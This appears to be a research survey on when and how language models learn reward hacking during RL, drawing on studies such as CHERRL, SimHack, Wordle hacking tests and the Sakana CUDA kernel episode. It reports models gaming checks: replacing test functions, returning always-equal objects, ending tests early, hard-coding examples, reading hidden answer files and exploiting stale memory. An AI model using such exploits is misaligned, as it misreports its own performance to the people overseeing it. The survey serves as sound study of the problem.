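Unlike the secret words, a real judge's biases often have a meaningful connection with the quality of an answer. For instance, a judge may favour a polite ending, which is more common in good medical advice than in good computer code. Wang and colleagues built a test environment called CHERRL to study how such connections affect when hacking occurs.

The researchers used two copies of the same language model as judges. One scored each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and its score served as the true reward. The other checked only whether the answer had a particular feature, and if so the training reward went up by 0.5. They recorded the true reward and the bonus separately so they could see when the model started earning one at the expense of the other. To check the first judge, two of the team scored a sample of answers by hand. Their scores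 differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers planted four biases, which favoured specific words or phrases, a warm tone, self-praise, and a rigid three-part format. They tested each bias in two sets of tasks, HealthBench (medical questions) and VerInstruct (instructions to follow). The favoured wording was "feel free" at the end of HealthBench answers and words related to "empower" in VerInstruct.

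They defined onset as the step at which the average bonus per answer passed a threshold between 0.08 and 0.12 and the feature appeared in 15–30% of the highest-scoring answers. Each bonus is worth 0.5, so an average of 0.08 to 0.12 means that 16–24% of answers already earn it. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

| Tasks | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
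|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Wording | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Wording | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | No hacking | – | – |
| HealthBench | Format | No hacking | – | – |

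The odds ratio shows whether the feature is more common in good answers than in bad ones before hacking begins. It is the odds of finding the feature in answers with a true reward above 0.5, divided by the odds of finding it in the other answers. For example, if 5% of good answers and 9% of bad ones contain self-praise, the ratio is (5/95) / (9/91), or 0.53. Wang and colleagues calculated the ratios in the table from the first 60 training steps.

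The two runs without hacking suggest that narrowness depends on the task as well as the bias. A bonus for a warm tone led to the earliest hacking on HealthBench but none on VerInstruct, while the format bonus led to hacking on VerInstruct but none on HealthBench. The model and the size of the bonus were the same, so the difference must come from the tasks or from chance.

CHERRL covers only flaws in how a judge applies a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* studied training in medicine and science without planted biases, and checked the results with three frontier models as judges. It separates errors by the training judge from faults in the rubric. When the rubric is at fault, even a strong judge that follows it prefers answers that judges without a rubric rate as worse. CHERRL would miss these faults because its measure of true reward follows the same rubric.

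### Discoverability and exploitability

Wang and colleagues describe each bias by how soon the model finds it (discoverability) and how fast the exploit then spreads (exploitability). They measure discoverability by the exploit's onset and exploitability by its growth after onset.

At least 16% of answers already earn the bonus by onset, so the model discovers the exploit well before then. A late onset could mean that the model took a long time to find the exploit, or that it found the exploit early but used it more often only slowly. Recording the step at which each feature first earned a bonus would show which happened.

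The measure of exploitability is clearer. On HealthBench, the share of answers with the favoured wording rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. On VerInstruct, the share with the favoured format took 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%. The team attributes the slower rise to the model's ability, since the format was the only feature that Qwen3-4B often failed to produce on request. But ability does not explain when exploitation starts, because self-praise was easy for the model and still took hold last on both sets of tasks.

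A larger bonus made the favoured wording spread sooner but had almost no effect on the favoured three-part format. The wording reached 20% of answers at step 139 with a bonus of 0.3, step 93 with 0.5 and step 80 with 1.0. The format reached 20% at steps 171, 171 and 169, so something other than the reward was holding it back. The model's ability may have been the limit, or the format may have spread mainly because it helped with the tasks themselves. A run without the bonus would show whether it helped.

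### Correlation with the task, or plain frequency

Wang and colleagues think hacking starts earlier when a feature is linked with good answers, and their evidence is the odds ratios. The features with the lowest ratios had the latest onsets, and the rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83. If the two were unrelated, six pairs would give a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 6% of the time.

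Most of the correlation comes from the two self-praise runs, which have the lowest ratios and the latest onsets. Among the other four runs, the rank correlation is only −0.4. The self-praise runs might have been late for any reason that applies to self-praise in general, such as its rarity.

The experiments with different bonus sizes provide a further test, and the results go against the theory.

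| Bonus | HealthBench wording: onset | Odds ratio | VerInstruct format: onset | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 133 | 0.79 | 316 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 91 | 0.91 | 301 | 0.86 |
| 1.0 | 70 | 0.87 | 262 | 0.95 |

With bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the format took hold about 180 to 190 steps later, although its higher odds ratio meant it should have taken hold first. When the team calculated the ratios from the first 30 steps, the format's was higher at all three bonus sizes.

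The odds ratios also seem too close together to produce such large differences in timing. Suppose a good answer scores 1 and a bad one 0, half of the answers without a feature are good, and the feature adds a bonus of 0.5. With an odds ratio of 0.53, about 35% of the answers with the feature are good, which lowers their average score by 0.15 before the bonus and leaves a net advantage of 0.35. With a ratio of 1.09, the net advantage is 0.52. If a feature spreads at a rate proportional to its advantage, the second should spread about 1.5 times as fast. In VerInstruct, favoured wording had the higher ratio and self-praise the lower one, but the onsets differed by a factor of four. The calculation simplifies the scores and leaves out indirect effects of training, but it suggests that something else contributed to the delay.

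Starting frequency is an obvious candidate, but Wang and colleagues do not list how often each feature appeared before training. They suspect that rarity prevented hacking in the two runs where none occurred. If so, rarity can presumably also delay hacking. The correlation leaves out those two runs, where rarity probably mattered most.

The odds ratio is also unreliable when a feature is rare. If self-praise appeared in only 20 of the early answers, 7 good and 13 bad, an odds ratio of 0.53 would have a 95% range from about 0.2 to 1.3. The published ratios come without ranges or counts.

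Six runs are therefore too few to separate the effect of a feature's correlation with the task from the effect of its frequency. A direct test would be to plant features that are equally common at the start, some found mostly in good answers and others mostly in bad ones, and train on each several times. Repeats matter because *SimHack* found that chance also affects onset.

The odds ratio may be a better guide to how much damage a bias does than to how soon the model finds it. Self-praise did the most harm on both sets of tasks. The HealthBench score was 47.4 after training without a bias, 44.4 with the wording bias, 43.2 with the tone bias and 36.1 with the self-praise bias, which is below the untrained model's 42.8. For the models trained on VerInstruct, the score on a separate instruction-following test was 33.3 without a bias, 27.3 with the wording or format bias, and 23.7 with the self-praise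 bias.

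## When training turns to loopholes in coding tasks

The hidden-word experiment apparently had only one training run per word, so it could not show how much the timing varied by chance. *SimHack* reports 325 runs on programming exercises from the website LeetCode, using 33 recipes (combinations of model, problem order and settings such as the learning rate). The runs produced more than 19.3 million rollouts and took about 9,000 processor-hours.

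The runs used GRPO to train Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, which have about 0.6 billion and 4 billion weights. A program earned half a point for compiling and three more points for passing the tests. Each run had one of two loopholes. In 305 runs, the model could supply its own version of the function that tests the program. In the other runs, passing the worked examples in the problem statement was enough for full marks, so the model could write those few answers directly into its code.

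Onset is the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack the reward. Most runs had 256 rollouts per step, so at onset the model produces at least 128 hacks in a single step.

A December 2025 experiment with the first loophole and the larger model, Qwen3-4B, gives a baseline for training without countermeasures. Before training, the model exploited the loophole, or tried to, in 0.09% of answers. In every run, hacks outnumbered correct answers within about 80 to 100 steps. After training, the models hacked in 79% of test answers, and in another 14% they solved the problem but still replaced the test function.

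At 256 rollouts per step, a rate of 0.09% gives about one attempt every four steps. The model was therefore trying the loophole almost from the beginning, and most of the 80 to 100 steps went into making those attempts more frequent.

### What brings onset forward

In *SimHack*, a higher hacking rate before training did not always lead to an earlier onset. Onset also varied widely between repeated runs of the same recipe. The median onset of five runs differed from the median of five others by 23.5% on average.

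The starting rate for the first loophole may be a poor guide to onset, partly because it includes failed attempts to cheat. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two other small models with a similar loophole, and both models tried to rewrite the tests in a large share of answers from the first step. Most attempts failed because the rewritten tests still checked the program's output and the program was wrong. After about ten steps, the models mostly returned to honest attempts. From about step 25, they went back to the loophole, this time with tests that checked nothing. The pattern was the same in five repeats with each model.

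Hacking began after fewer training steps in runs with more rollouts per problem, which ranged from 8 to 64. *SimHack* gives the natural explanation that a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare hack. But each step then requires more rollouts. Under the GRPO formula for rare exploits, going from 16 to 64 rollouts per problem roughly halves the number of steps before hacking begins and roughly doubles the total number of rollouts.

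The order of the problems mattered too. Starting with easy problems, as trainers often do, led to hacking earlier than many of the other orders did. The suggested reason is that this order leaves the hard problems together at the end, where there are few honest solutions for training to reward instead of hacks.

The arithmetic of GRPO supports this. A single successful hack alongside 15 failures has an advantage of 3.9. If eight of the other 15 answers are correct, the hack and each correct answer have an advantage of only 0.9.

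Wu and Tang tested the effect of competition more directly by limiting how many correct answers could contribute to each update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, successful hacking took over sooner. With easier problems and no limit, one of the two models never went back to the loophole. These results support the explanation, but they do not test it on easy-first training because Wu and Tang did not vary the order of the problems.

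*SimHack* also looked for orderings that would delay hacking. It compared candidates in a simulator, chose four hand-designed ones, and trained real models on them. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orderings: random, easiest first, most hackable first and most hackable last. Hacking began early with the easiest-first ordering, so the delay compared with random order alone may be smaller.

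Some of the delay could also come from how the team measured onset. They calculated the hacking rate at each step from the problems scheduled for that step, so an ordering that postpones the most hackable problems lowers the early hacking rate even if it doesn't affect what the model learns.

A fixed set of test problems would avoid this. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a study of language models that grade mathematics, every ten training steps the model answers the same 100 problems twice. An exploit's onset is the first of two consecutive tests in which its rate is at least five percentage points above its starting level. This definition also avoids counting errors that the grader made from the beginning as learned hacking.

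The chosen orderings raised the share of honest correct solutions before onset by a relative 4.7%. A later onset gives the model more time to learn honest solutions, which could explain part of the gain.

### Predicting onset without training the model

The simulator ignores the network's weights and tracks only how likely the model is to solve or hack each problem. It works as follows:

1. Sample answers from the untrained model to estimate its chances of solving each problem, hacking it, or doing something else.
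2. Take the problems that the recipe schedules for the next step, and draw the planned number of rollouts using those chances.
3. Score the rollouts and calculate each one's advantage within its group, as GRPO does.
4. Use the advantages to update the chances for every problem, including those not in this step.
5. Return to step 2 until training would end.

The update works on logits. Let Δ be the change so far in a problem's logit for solving or hacking. Leaving out a term that smooths the changes over time, each step gives

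new Δ = Δ + η(AΔ + b),

where η scales with the learning rate. The numbers A and b depend on the problem and on the rollouts just drawn. A strengthens or weakens the change that has already taken place, and b adds new pressure. At the start every Δ is zero, so only b can set the process going. It can raise a problem's chance of a hack even if the model has never hacked that problem.

The simulator has to learn how strongly each problem affects the others. Each problem has two short lists of numbers for each behaviour, one for its influence on other problems and one for its response to them. Multiplying one problem's influence list by another's response list gives the effect of the first on the second. This avoids learning a separate number for every pair, which with 992 problems would mean nearly a million numbers for hacking alone.

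The team fitted these numbers to ten runs of the smaller model, all with the same random order, and then predicted the onset of eight recipes for the larger one. For each recipe, they compared the median of 100 simulated runs with the median of real runs. The average error was 11.3%, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Predictions from five real runs of the target recipe were less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because the median of five runs depends heavily on chance. For the eight orderings, the rank correlation between simulated and real onsets was 0.79.

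One of the eight recipes, which had a lower learning rate, makes the average error look slightly better than it should. Both methods predicted its onset with no error. Probably most of its runs never reached 50%, in which case the team counted the last step as the onset. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9%.

The first step of the simulation also takes a lot of sampling. For the first loophole, the team sampled 1,024 answers to each problem, or about a million in total, as many as 17 average training runs produce. But a hack with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each answer would still be absent from the whole sample about 36% of the time, and from any one problem's answers 99.9% of the time. The simulator assigns a small minimum chance to any behaviour that does not appear in the sample. It can therefore forecast how a known loophole will spread, but not when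 training will find one that was absent from both the sampled answers and the earlier runs.

### How hacking spreads between problems

When many problems share a loophole, a model does not have to discover it separately on each one. Suppose each rollout has a one in 200 chance of a hack on ten of the 992 problems and a one in a million chance on the rest. With 16 rollouts per problem in each pass through the data, a hard-to-hack problem would take 62,500 passes on average to produce its first hack. Across the whole set, a hack would occur about every 76 steps, or a little more than one pass, and nearly all the hacks would come from the ten easy problems.

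Each of these hacks can raise the chance of hacking on other problems. If every hack added 0.1 to the hacking logit of every problem, 138 hacks on any problems in the set would turn a one-in-a-million chance into a 50% chance. The wait for the first hack depends on the average chance of hacking over the training set, which a few unusual problems can largely determine. After that, the spread of hacking depends on how well the trick transfers to other problems.

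The fitted simulator can rank problems by how much a hack on each one promotes hacking on the others. For the second loophole, the three highest-ranked problems all had shortcut or hard-coded answers. One program returned stored answers for the worked examples and zero for anything else. Clear hard-coding was at first much rarer than faulty programs that happened to pass the examples, but it eventually dominated training, probably because it works on any problem with visible examples, whereas a faulty program passes only by luck.

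Hacking does not always spread so easily. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, each of which works only on its own faulty checker. The group tried many forms of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion weights, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits.

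EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry hacking over from one problem to another. To check this, the group fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 others. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new ones. When not asked, GPT-OSS used them in about 25% of cases and Qwen in under 5%.

The model family cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the replaceable test function within 100 steps. The set of problems probably matters too. Each of the 26 exploit types works on only about 29 problems on average, so a trick learned on one problem earns no reward on most of the others, whereas each LeetCode loophole worked on every problem in its set.

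A model's readiness to carry hacking over has no effect until the model produces a hack. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, taught four models about three loopholes by training them on synthetic documents. They then trained the models on coding problems without mentioning the loopholes in the prompt. The two Olmo models learned to hack, but only after the team used larger groups and encouraged more exploration. The two GPT-OSS models did not learn to hack in either of their two runs. When the prompt described the loopholes and told the models not to use them, all four models learned to hack under most settings.

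### Signs before hacking becomes common

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for changes in a model that come before frequent hacking. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, a coding model with 14 billion weights, on about 3,200 contest problems. The proxy reward came from an incomplete set of tests, and the true reward came from a full set. The testing software had three loopholes. A program could return an object that compares as equal to any answer, stop before the tests ran, or change a file that controls how the software reports results.

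At each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training), the team showed the model the same set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether it would pass a limited set of tests, and how it could pass without solving the task. Two other language models graded the replies from 0 to 5. The combined probe score is the share of hacked solutions for which all three replies earned at least a 4.

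| Change during training | Step |
|---|---|
| Model begins to judge correctness | 27 |
| Model begins to predict what the tests accept | 47 |
| Model begins to explain exploits | 103 |
| Combined probe score passes 35% | 124 |
| Hacking rate reaches 25% in two checks in a row | 164 |

The probe score therefore rose about 40 steps before the hacking rate. The exact gap depends on the two thresholds, but Beigi and colleagues report that the probe score also rose first at nearby threshold values.

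The probe score also helped predict hacking at checkpoints where hacking was still rare. Among checkpoints with a hacking rate below 5%, the rate 20 steps later was 37% if the probe score was high and 5% if it was low. However, the probe score and the hacking rate both rise during training, so the checkpoints with high scores probably also came later in their runs. A fair test would compare the probe score with a forecast based on the step number and the recent trend in hacking.

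Examples from this study suggest that the model found the exploit early in the quiet period before onset, rather than spending that period searching for it. By step 40, the model had submitted an object that compares as equal to any answer, and its reasoning treated this as a legitimate solution. This was at least 120 steps before onset and about 60 steps before the probes showed that the model could explain exploits. By step 140, its reasoning acknowledged that the same trick would pass the tests without solving the problem.

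For much of the quiet period, training was therefore making the exploit more common, while the model got better at recognising what the exploit did. Prime Intellect also attributes the long waits for its rarest words to a "search" phase, although the untrained model already used those words occasionally.

Early exploits seem to be partly accidental. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* tracked GPT-OSS 20B as it learned from examples of exploits through ordinary fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. Of 56 exploits at an early checkpoint, 62.5% came with reasoning that contained no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". At a later checkpoint, the share fell to 16.7% of 192 exploits.

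EleutherAI tried to measure exploits too rare for direct sampling by starting the model's reasoning with words that tend to lead to an exploit and counting how often one followed. It weighted each exploit by the chance that the model would have written those words itself. At the first checkpoint, this method estimated an exploit rate of about three in a billion, while direct sampling gave about three in 10,000. The method missed most early exploits because they did not begin with reasoning about exploits.

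The trend in these estimates was more useful than their size. The trend over the first few checkpoints perfectly separated six cases in which an exploit later became common from ten in which it did not. But eight of those ten came from models trained on unrelated data, which made the test much easier than predicting the outcome of a real training run.

A model can also keep its ability to hack after it stops hacking. At step 180, when about 40% of answers were hacks, Beigi and colleagues switched a copy of their model to the full set of tests. The hacking rate fell to 3%, but the probe score stayed near 73%. After 80 steps they restored the faulty tests, and hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps. It had taken 164 steps to reach that level the first time.

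They link the quick return of hacking to what the model had retained. But the second round also had a head start, because 3% of answers were still hacks. Training a model that starts with the same hacking rate but has never learned these exploits could separate the two explanations.

In other copies of the model, the team closed two of the three loopholes. After 60 steps, 49% to 61% of answers exploited the remaining loophole, depending on which one it was. Probe replies about that loophole improved 12 to 17 steps before its use increased.

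### Whether starting frequency predicts onset

Prime Intellect found that secret words took over sooner when they were more common at the start. This seems to conflict with the LeetCode results, but the two studies varied different things.

| | Prime Intellect | *SimHack* |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | The secret word, and with it the starting frequency | Problem order, rollouts, learning rate, model size and loophole |
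| What stayed fixed | Model, story prompt, batch size, learning rate and reward formula | Training method, reward for success and source of the problems |
| Runs | Apparently one per word | About ten per recipe on average |

The hidden-word runs compare exploits that differ mainly in frequency, so the more common exploit starts with an advantage. The LeetCode runs had only two starting models, which differ in their hacking rates but also in which problems they can solve and how readily an update on one problem affects others. These other differences can cause a model that hacks more often at first to reach onset later.

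A model's ability can matter as much as frequency. In the experiments by Beigi and colleagues, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights ended training with a hacking rate of 8%, compared with 48% for a model with seven billion weights and 65% for one with 14 billion.

Two exploits that start at the same frequency can also take hold at different times. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows this in a simple mathematical model trained with exact gradients. Its test cases start with the same shares of accepted answers and hacks, and differ only in the features of the rejected answers. In one case, correctness rises briefly and then falls as hacking takes over, while in another it rises throughout the simulation. Training moves the policy away from rejected answers, which can favour either hacks or honest solutions, depending on the features of those answers.

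How often the model hacks at the start still matters in the LeetCode runs. The simulator that predicted the onset of hacking in these runs uses the starting chance of a hack on each problem, the order of the problems and the number of rollouts. The average chance alone would not show whether the hacks occur on problems the model can already solve or on problems where every honest attempt fails.

The size of the effects also helps reconcile the findings. The chosen orderings roughly doubled the time to onset, as would halving an exploit's starting frequency under the 1/p law for amplification. A change of recipe can therefore offset a twofold difference in starting frequency, but none of these experiments suggests that it could offset a thousandfold one.

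## Models that can work out where the flaw is

Knowledge alone can make a thousandfold difference to how often a model tries an exploit at the start. Suppose an exploit needs one particular line of code, 30 characters long. A search that picks each character at random from the 95 printable ones would produce that line about once in 2 × 10⁵⁹ attempts. But before any reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B tried to replace the function that tests its programs in about one of every 1,100 answers to LeetCode problems. It had presumably learned how people write test functions from the code in its pretraining data.

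For a search that uses knowledge, the hit probability has three parts:

chance of an exploit = chance of identifying the flaw × chance of then trying to exploit it × chance that the attempt works.

Suppose a model identifies a flaw in 1% of its answers, tries to exploit it in half of those, and succeeds in a fifth of its attempts. The exploit then appears in one answer in 1,000. A hint that reveals the flaw would raise this to one in ten without any change to the reward. The model does not have to identify the flaw through explicit reasoning, because a habit copied from other code can have the same effect.

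### Capability thresholds

More capable agents can exploit flaws that weaker ones miss, even if neither has information about how the score works. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained neural networks by trial and error on four tasks: controlling traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for these tasks and varied the number of weights in the networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

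Optimising five of the nine proxies led to a low true reward. In four of those cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once the networks passed a certain size, and their behaviour changed at the same point. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition.

In one traffic task, the aim was to shorten the average commute, but the proxy measured average speed. Smaller networks let a car from a side road merge into the main traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car before it could merge. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, and all 21 would travel at 14 if another merged. Stopping that car gives an average speed of 14.3 across the 21 cars, so the proxy reward is higher, but the stopped car never arrives.

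Random exploration probably included some braking at every network size, because stopping a car is a simple action. The size threshold therefore seems to depend more on which behaviours training could build up and keep than on which ones it sampled. The true reward also fell when the team let the network control acceleration in finer steps, while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

Tests on an early version of a policy would have given little warning. In most cases, the proxy and true rewards were strongly correlated across 30 rollouts from the first 1% of training. Those rollouts are unlikely to include behaviour that develops only later in training. Extrapolating from smaller networks would also have missed the sudden drops.

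However, greater capability did not always lead to hacking. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose. Some agents did exploit a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued.

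### Wordle with the answer in a file

The agents in those experiments could find a flaw only by acting and receiving a reward. A language model can also look for one by inspecting its environment. In the word game Wordle, a player guesses a secret five-letter word and learns after each guess which letters are right. A random string of five letters has about a one in 12 million chance of being the answer. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, the model could also open files on a simulated computer without using a turn, and one file contained the secret word. Opening that file counted as a hack.

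GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all opened the file when they played ten games in a row with memory of the earlier ones, though often only after several games. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 never did. Each model played 20 of these sequences, so the true rate for a model that never opened the file could still be as high as about 14% per sequence.

The paper describes hacking as addictive because models that did it once almost always did it again, but memory could explain this, since a model that has found the file is almost certain to identify the flaw in the next game. The exploit became common after a single success with no change to the weights, whereas in reinforcement learning this usually takes many weight updates.

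A second experiment varied how hard the file was to find, with 30 runs per model at each of six levels. At the easiest level, the prompt gave the file's location. At the next level, the file was in the starting folder among several others. At higher levels it was inside subfolders, and at the hardest it was also encrypted, with the key in a separate folder.

Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 hacked in every run at the easiest level and in none at the other five. Both could evidently use the exploit but did not look for it. Alternatively, they may have treated the file's location in the prompt as permission to open it. The other three models hacked less often as the file became harder to find.

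Most models also hacked more often when the game was harder, for example when they had two guesses instead of six. The models were not being trained in these tests, so the increase cannot have come from reward strengthening the exploit. More likely, models look for other methods when honest play seems unlikely to succeed. In one game with two guesses, a model read the game's source code and noticed that the program filled out short guesses with letters from the secret word. A player that submitted only five-letter words would never trigger this bug, however many games it played.

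A model that never hacks in one setting may do so in another. Across a wider set of games, GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden answer but exploited bugs in the game code in 28% of sequences. Qwen3.6-Plus opened hidden answers in 12% of sequences and exploited bugs in 50%, while Kimi K2.5 opened hidden answers in 1.8% and exploited bugs in 40%.

Some of these hacks may have been innocent. The prompt mentioned the files and did not forbid opening them, so a model could have opened them out of curiosity and found the answer. The paper acknowledges this, but reports that many models wrote that they were cheating before they did it. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced the rate, but not to zero.

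### Learning about exploits from documents and examples

A model can also learn about a flaw before training begins. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). According to *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), they showed that reinforcement learning can bring out hacks based on what a model already knows about how its code runs and how the tests work.

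Hu and colleagues used a similar design with four open models of 7 to 14 billion weights. They first trained the models on synthetic documents about a testing system with three loopholes, then ran 500 steps of GRPO on 1,461 difficult contest problems, with instructions that did not mention the loopholes. They counted a program as a hack only if it contained one of the three known exploits, passed the faulty tests and failed a stricter version of those tests.

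All four models learned to hack, but they favoured different loopholes. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly ended the tests early, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly changed how the software reported results. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B started hacking later and did it less often. Reading about all three loopholes made them available to the models, but did not determine which one training would amplify.

In another version of the experiment, the prompt described the loopholes during training, with wording that ranged from requesting their use to banning it. All four models learned to hack here too. A ban delayed hacking and made it less common but did not prevent it.

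Documents alone were not enough to teach the two GPT-OSS models that Golechha, Black and Bloom trained to hack. One possible reason for the difference is that the problems in the newer study were so hard that the models rarely solved them honestly, which left few honest solutions to compete with the hacks.

Models can also pick up an exploit from examples, without training. Hu and colleagues showed programs that had passed the faulty tests to 14 models, then asked the models to solve different problems. The examples came from two of the models that had learned to hack. The table shows what percentage of the new programs were confirmed hacks for six of the 14 models.

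| Model that saw the examples | 3 examples, mostly changing how results are reported | 10 examples, same source | 10 examples, mostly ending the tests early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5 | 84.9 | 18.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1 | 76.5 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2 | 40.9 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1 | 17.4 | 12.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

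Capability alone does not explain these results. GPT-5.5, a strong model, almost never copied the exploit. The original Qwen2.5-Coder-14B almost never copied it either, although a trained copy of it produced many of the examples. Hu and colleagues argue that a model must be both able and willing to use the exploit. They also suggest that models copied the changes to test reporting more often because those changes looked like ordinary test code, whereas a command to stop the program looked out of place.

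The examples had this effect only if the model that produced them had both read the documents and gone through reinforcement learning. Models that had done only one of these passed on almost no hacks.

The team also let the exploit pass along a chain of models, each of which saw only programs from the one before. On hard problems, hacks often continued to appear after the original source had left the chain, and in some chains they became more common. A rough calculation, based on quantities from the team's own analysis, shows why difficulty matters. Suppose each model sees k passing programs, of which a small fraction x are hacks. It then sees a hack with probability of about kx. Let θ be the chance that it copies the hack, and u the chance that it passes honestly if it sees no hacks. The fraction of hacks among the next set of passing programs is about

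x × kθ/u.

Rare hacks therefore spread if kθ is greater than u. With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, they spread when the models solve fewer than half of the problems honestly. If the models solve a quarter honestly, the fraction of hacks doubles at each step while it is small.

### Language models as mutation operators

The evolutionary searches that found simulator bugs in the 1990s changed their candidates at random. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to rewrite some of the best programs found so far. A verifier program scores the results, and the best go into later prompts. AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of samples from a language model, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions.

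Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. They observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited weak verifiers instead of solving the problem. One kind of weak verifier checked a condition only at certain points when it had to hold everywhere. For example, suppose a function must never be negative, but the verifier checks it only at multiples of h. The function −sin²(πx/h) passes because it is zero there, although it is negative everywhere else.

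Georgiev and colleagues do not report how many candidates the system tried before it first cheated. The number of language-model samples would also understate the search, because each program in their usual set-up runs its own search for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and can test millions of mathematical objects. A few thousand programs could therefore test billions of objects.

This makes it hard to tell how much of the cheating depended on the language model identifying the verifier's weakness. An ordinary numerical search inside one of the programs could also have pushed a function below zero between the checked points, because doing so raised the score. A score that rose gradually in this way would suit AlphaEvolve, which works best when it can make gradual improvements and sometimes struggles when it can't.

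A small hint can greatly change what AlphaEvolve finds. In one problem, the goal was to find the smallest set of points with a certain geometric property in a q × q grid. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. The researchers then told it that a set leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, but not how to construct one. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually matched it. When q is about 10,000, this increases the number of points left out from roughly 90,000 to a million, ignoring constants. Just the information that a flaw exists might help a search find an exploit in the same way.

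Sakana AI built a similar system to speed up CUDA kernels, which are short programs that run on graphics processors. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, reported in February that the system had matched or beaten the standard software on 186 of 250 tasks. The median speed-up on those tasks was 1.52 times, and a few kernels appeared to be at least 50 times faster. The system worked as follows:

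1. Show several language models up to five correct kernels, in order from slowest to fastest.
2. Ask for four new kernels.
3. Check whether their output is correct, and measure their speed.
4. Add the results to the collection and repeat.

Within four days, Sakana acknowledged that some of the results were false. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company said the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check. In a longer copy of the statement, on a web page titled *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana thanked outside readers for discovering this and added that the system could also find other exploits.

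Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update of the benchmark that Sakana used, describes a common exploit that also involves memory. The kernel does nothing, but the evaluation code reads its output from previously used memory. If that memory still contains the correct answer, the empty kernel passes and is extremely fast.

A language model could write such a kernel without understanding the flaw. Many early attempts at a kernel fail, and one that wrote no output might have passed by accident. Its speed would then have put it last in the list of examples, and language models copying it from there would have spread the exploit, much as models in the chains copied hacks from one another.

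*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) puts Sakana's published archive at about 30,000 kernels, or 120 per task. An exploit that occurred in one kernel in a million would have only a 3% chance of appearing in an archive of that size. Sakana found its exploit in several cases, so the exploit was probably much more common.

A later paper by Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, tested a revised system on 200 of the original tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times without the tasks that had known faults. Some of the false speed-ups were between 50 and 120 times, and four false speed-ups of 100 times would be enough to account for the whole difference.

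### When rarity still protects

An exploit's length or complexity gives much less protection when a model has information about how to carry it out. Blind exploration would almost never find Alex Turner's example of a glitch that takes 300 precise actions, but a model could follow written instructions for it. The relevant probability is then the chance that the model has the instructions and acts on them.

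A model with internet access can also use information it has never learned. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a training run in which a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, jumped by 20% over a weekend. Its scores on other benchmarks did not, and Poolside traced the jump to an exploit. Poolside also found the model collecting reference solutions from the web. The forum post *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that frontier models increasingly exploit the evaluation software on realistic programming tasks, even when an honest solution is possible.

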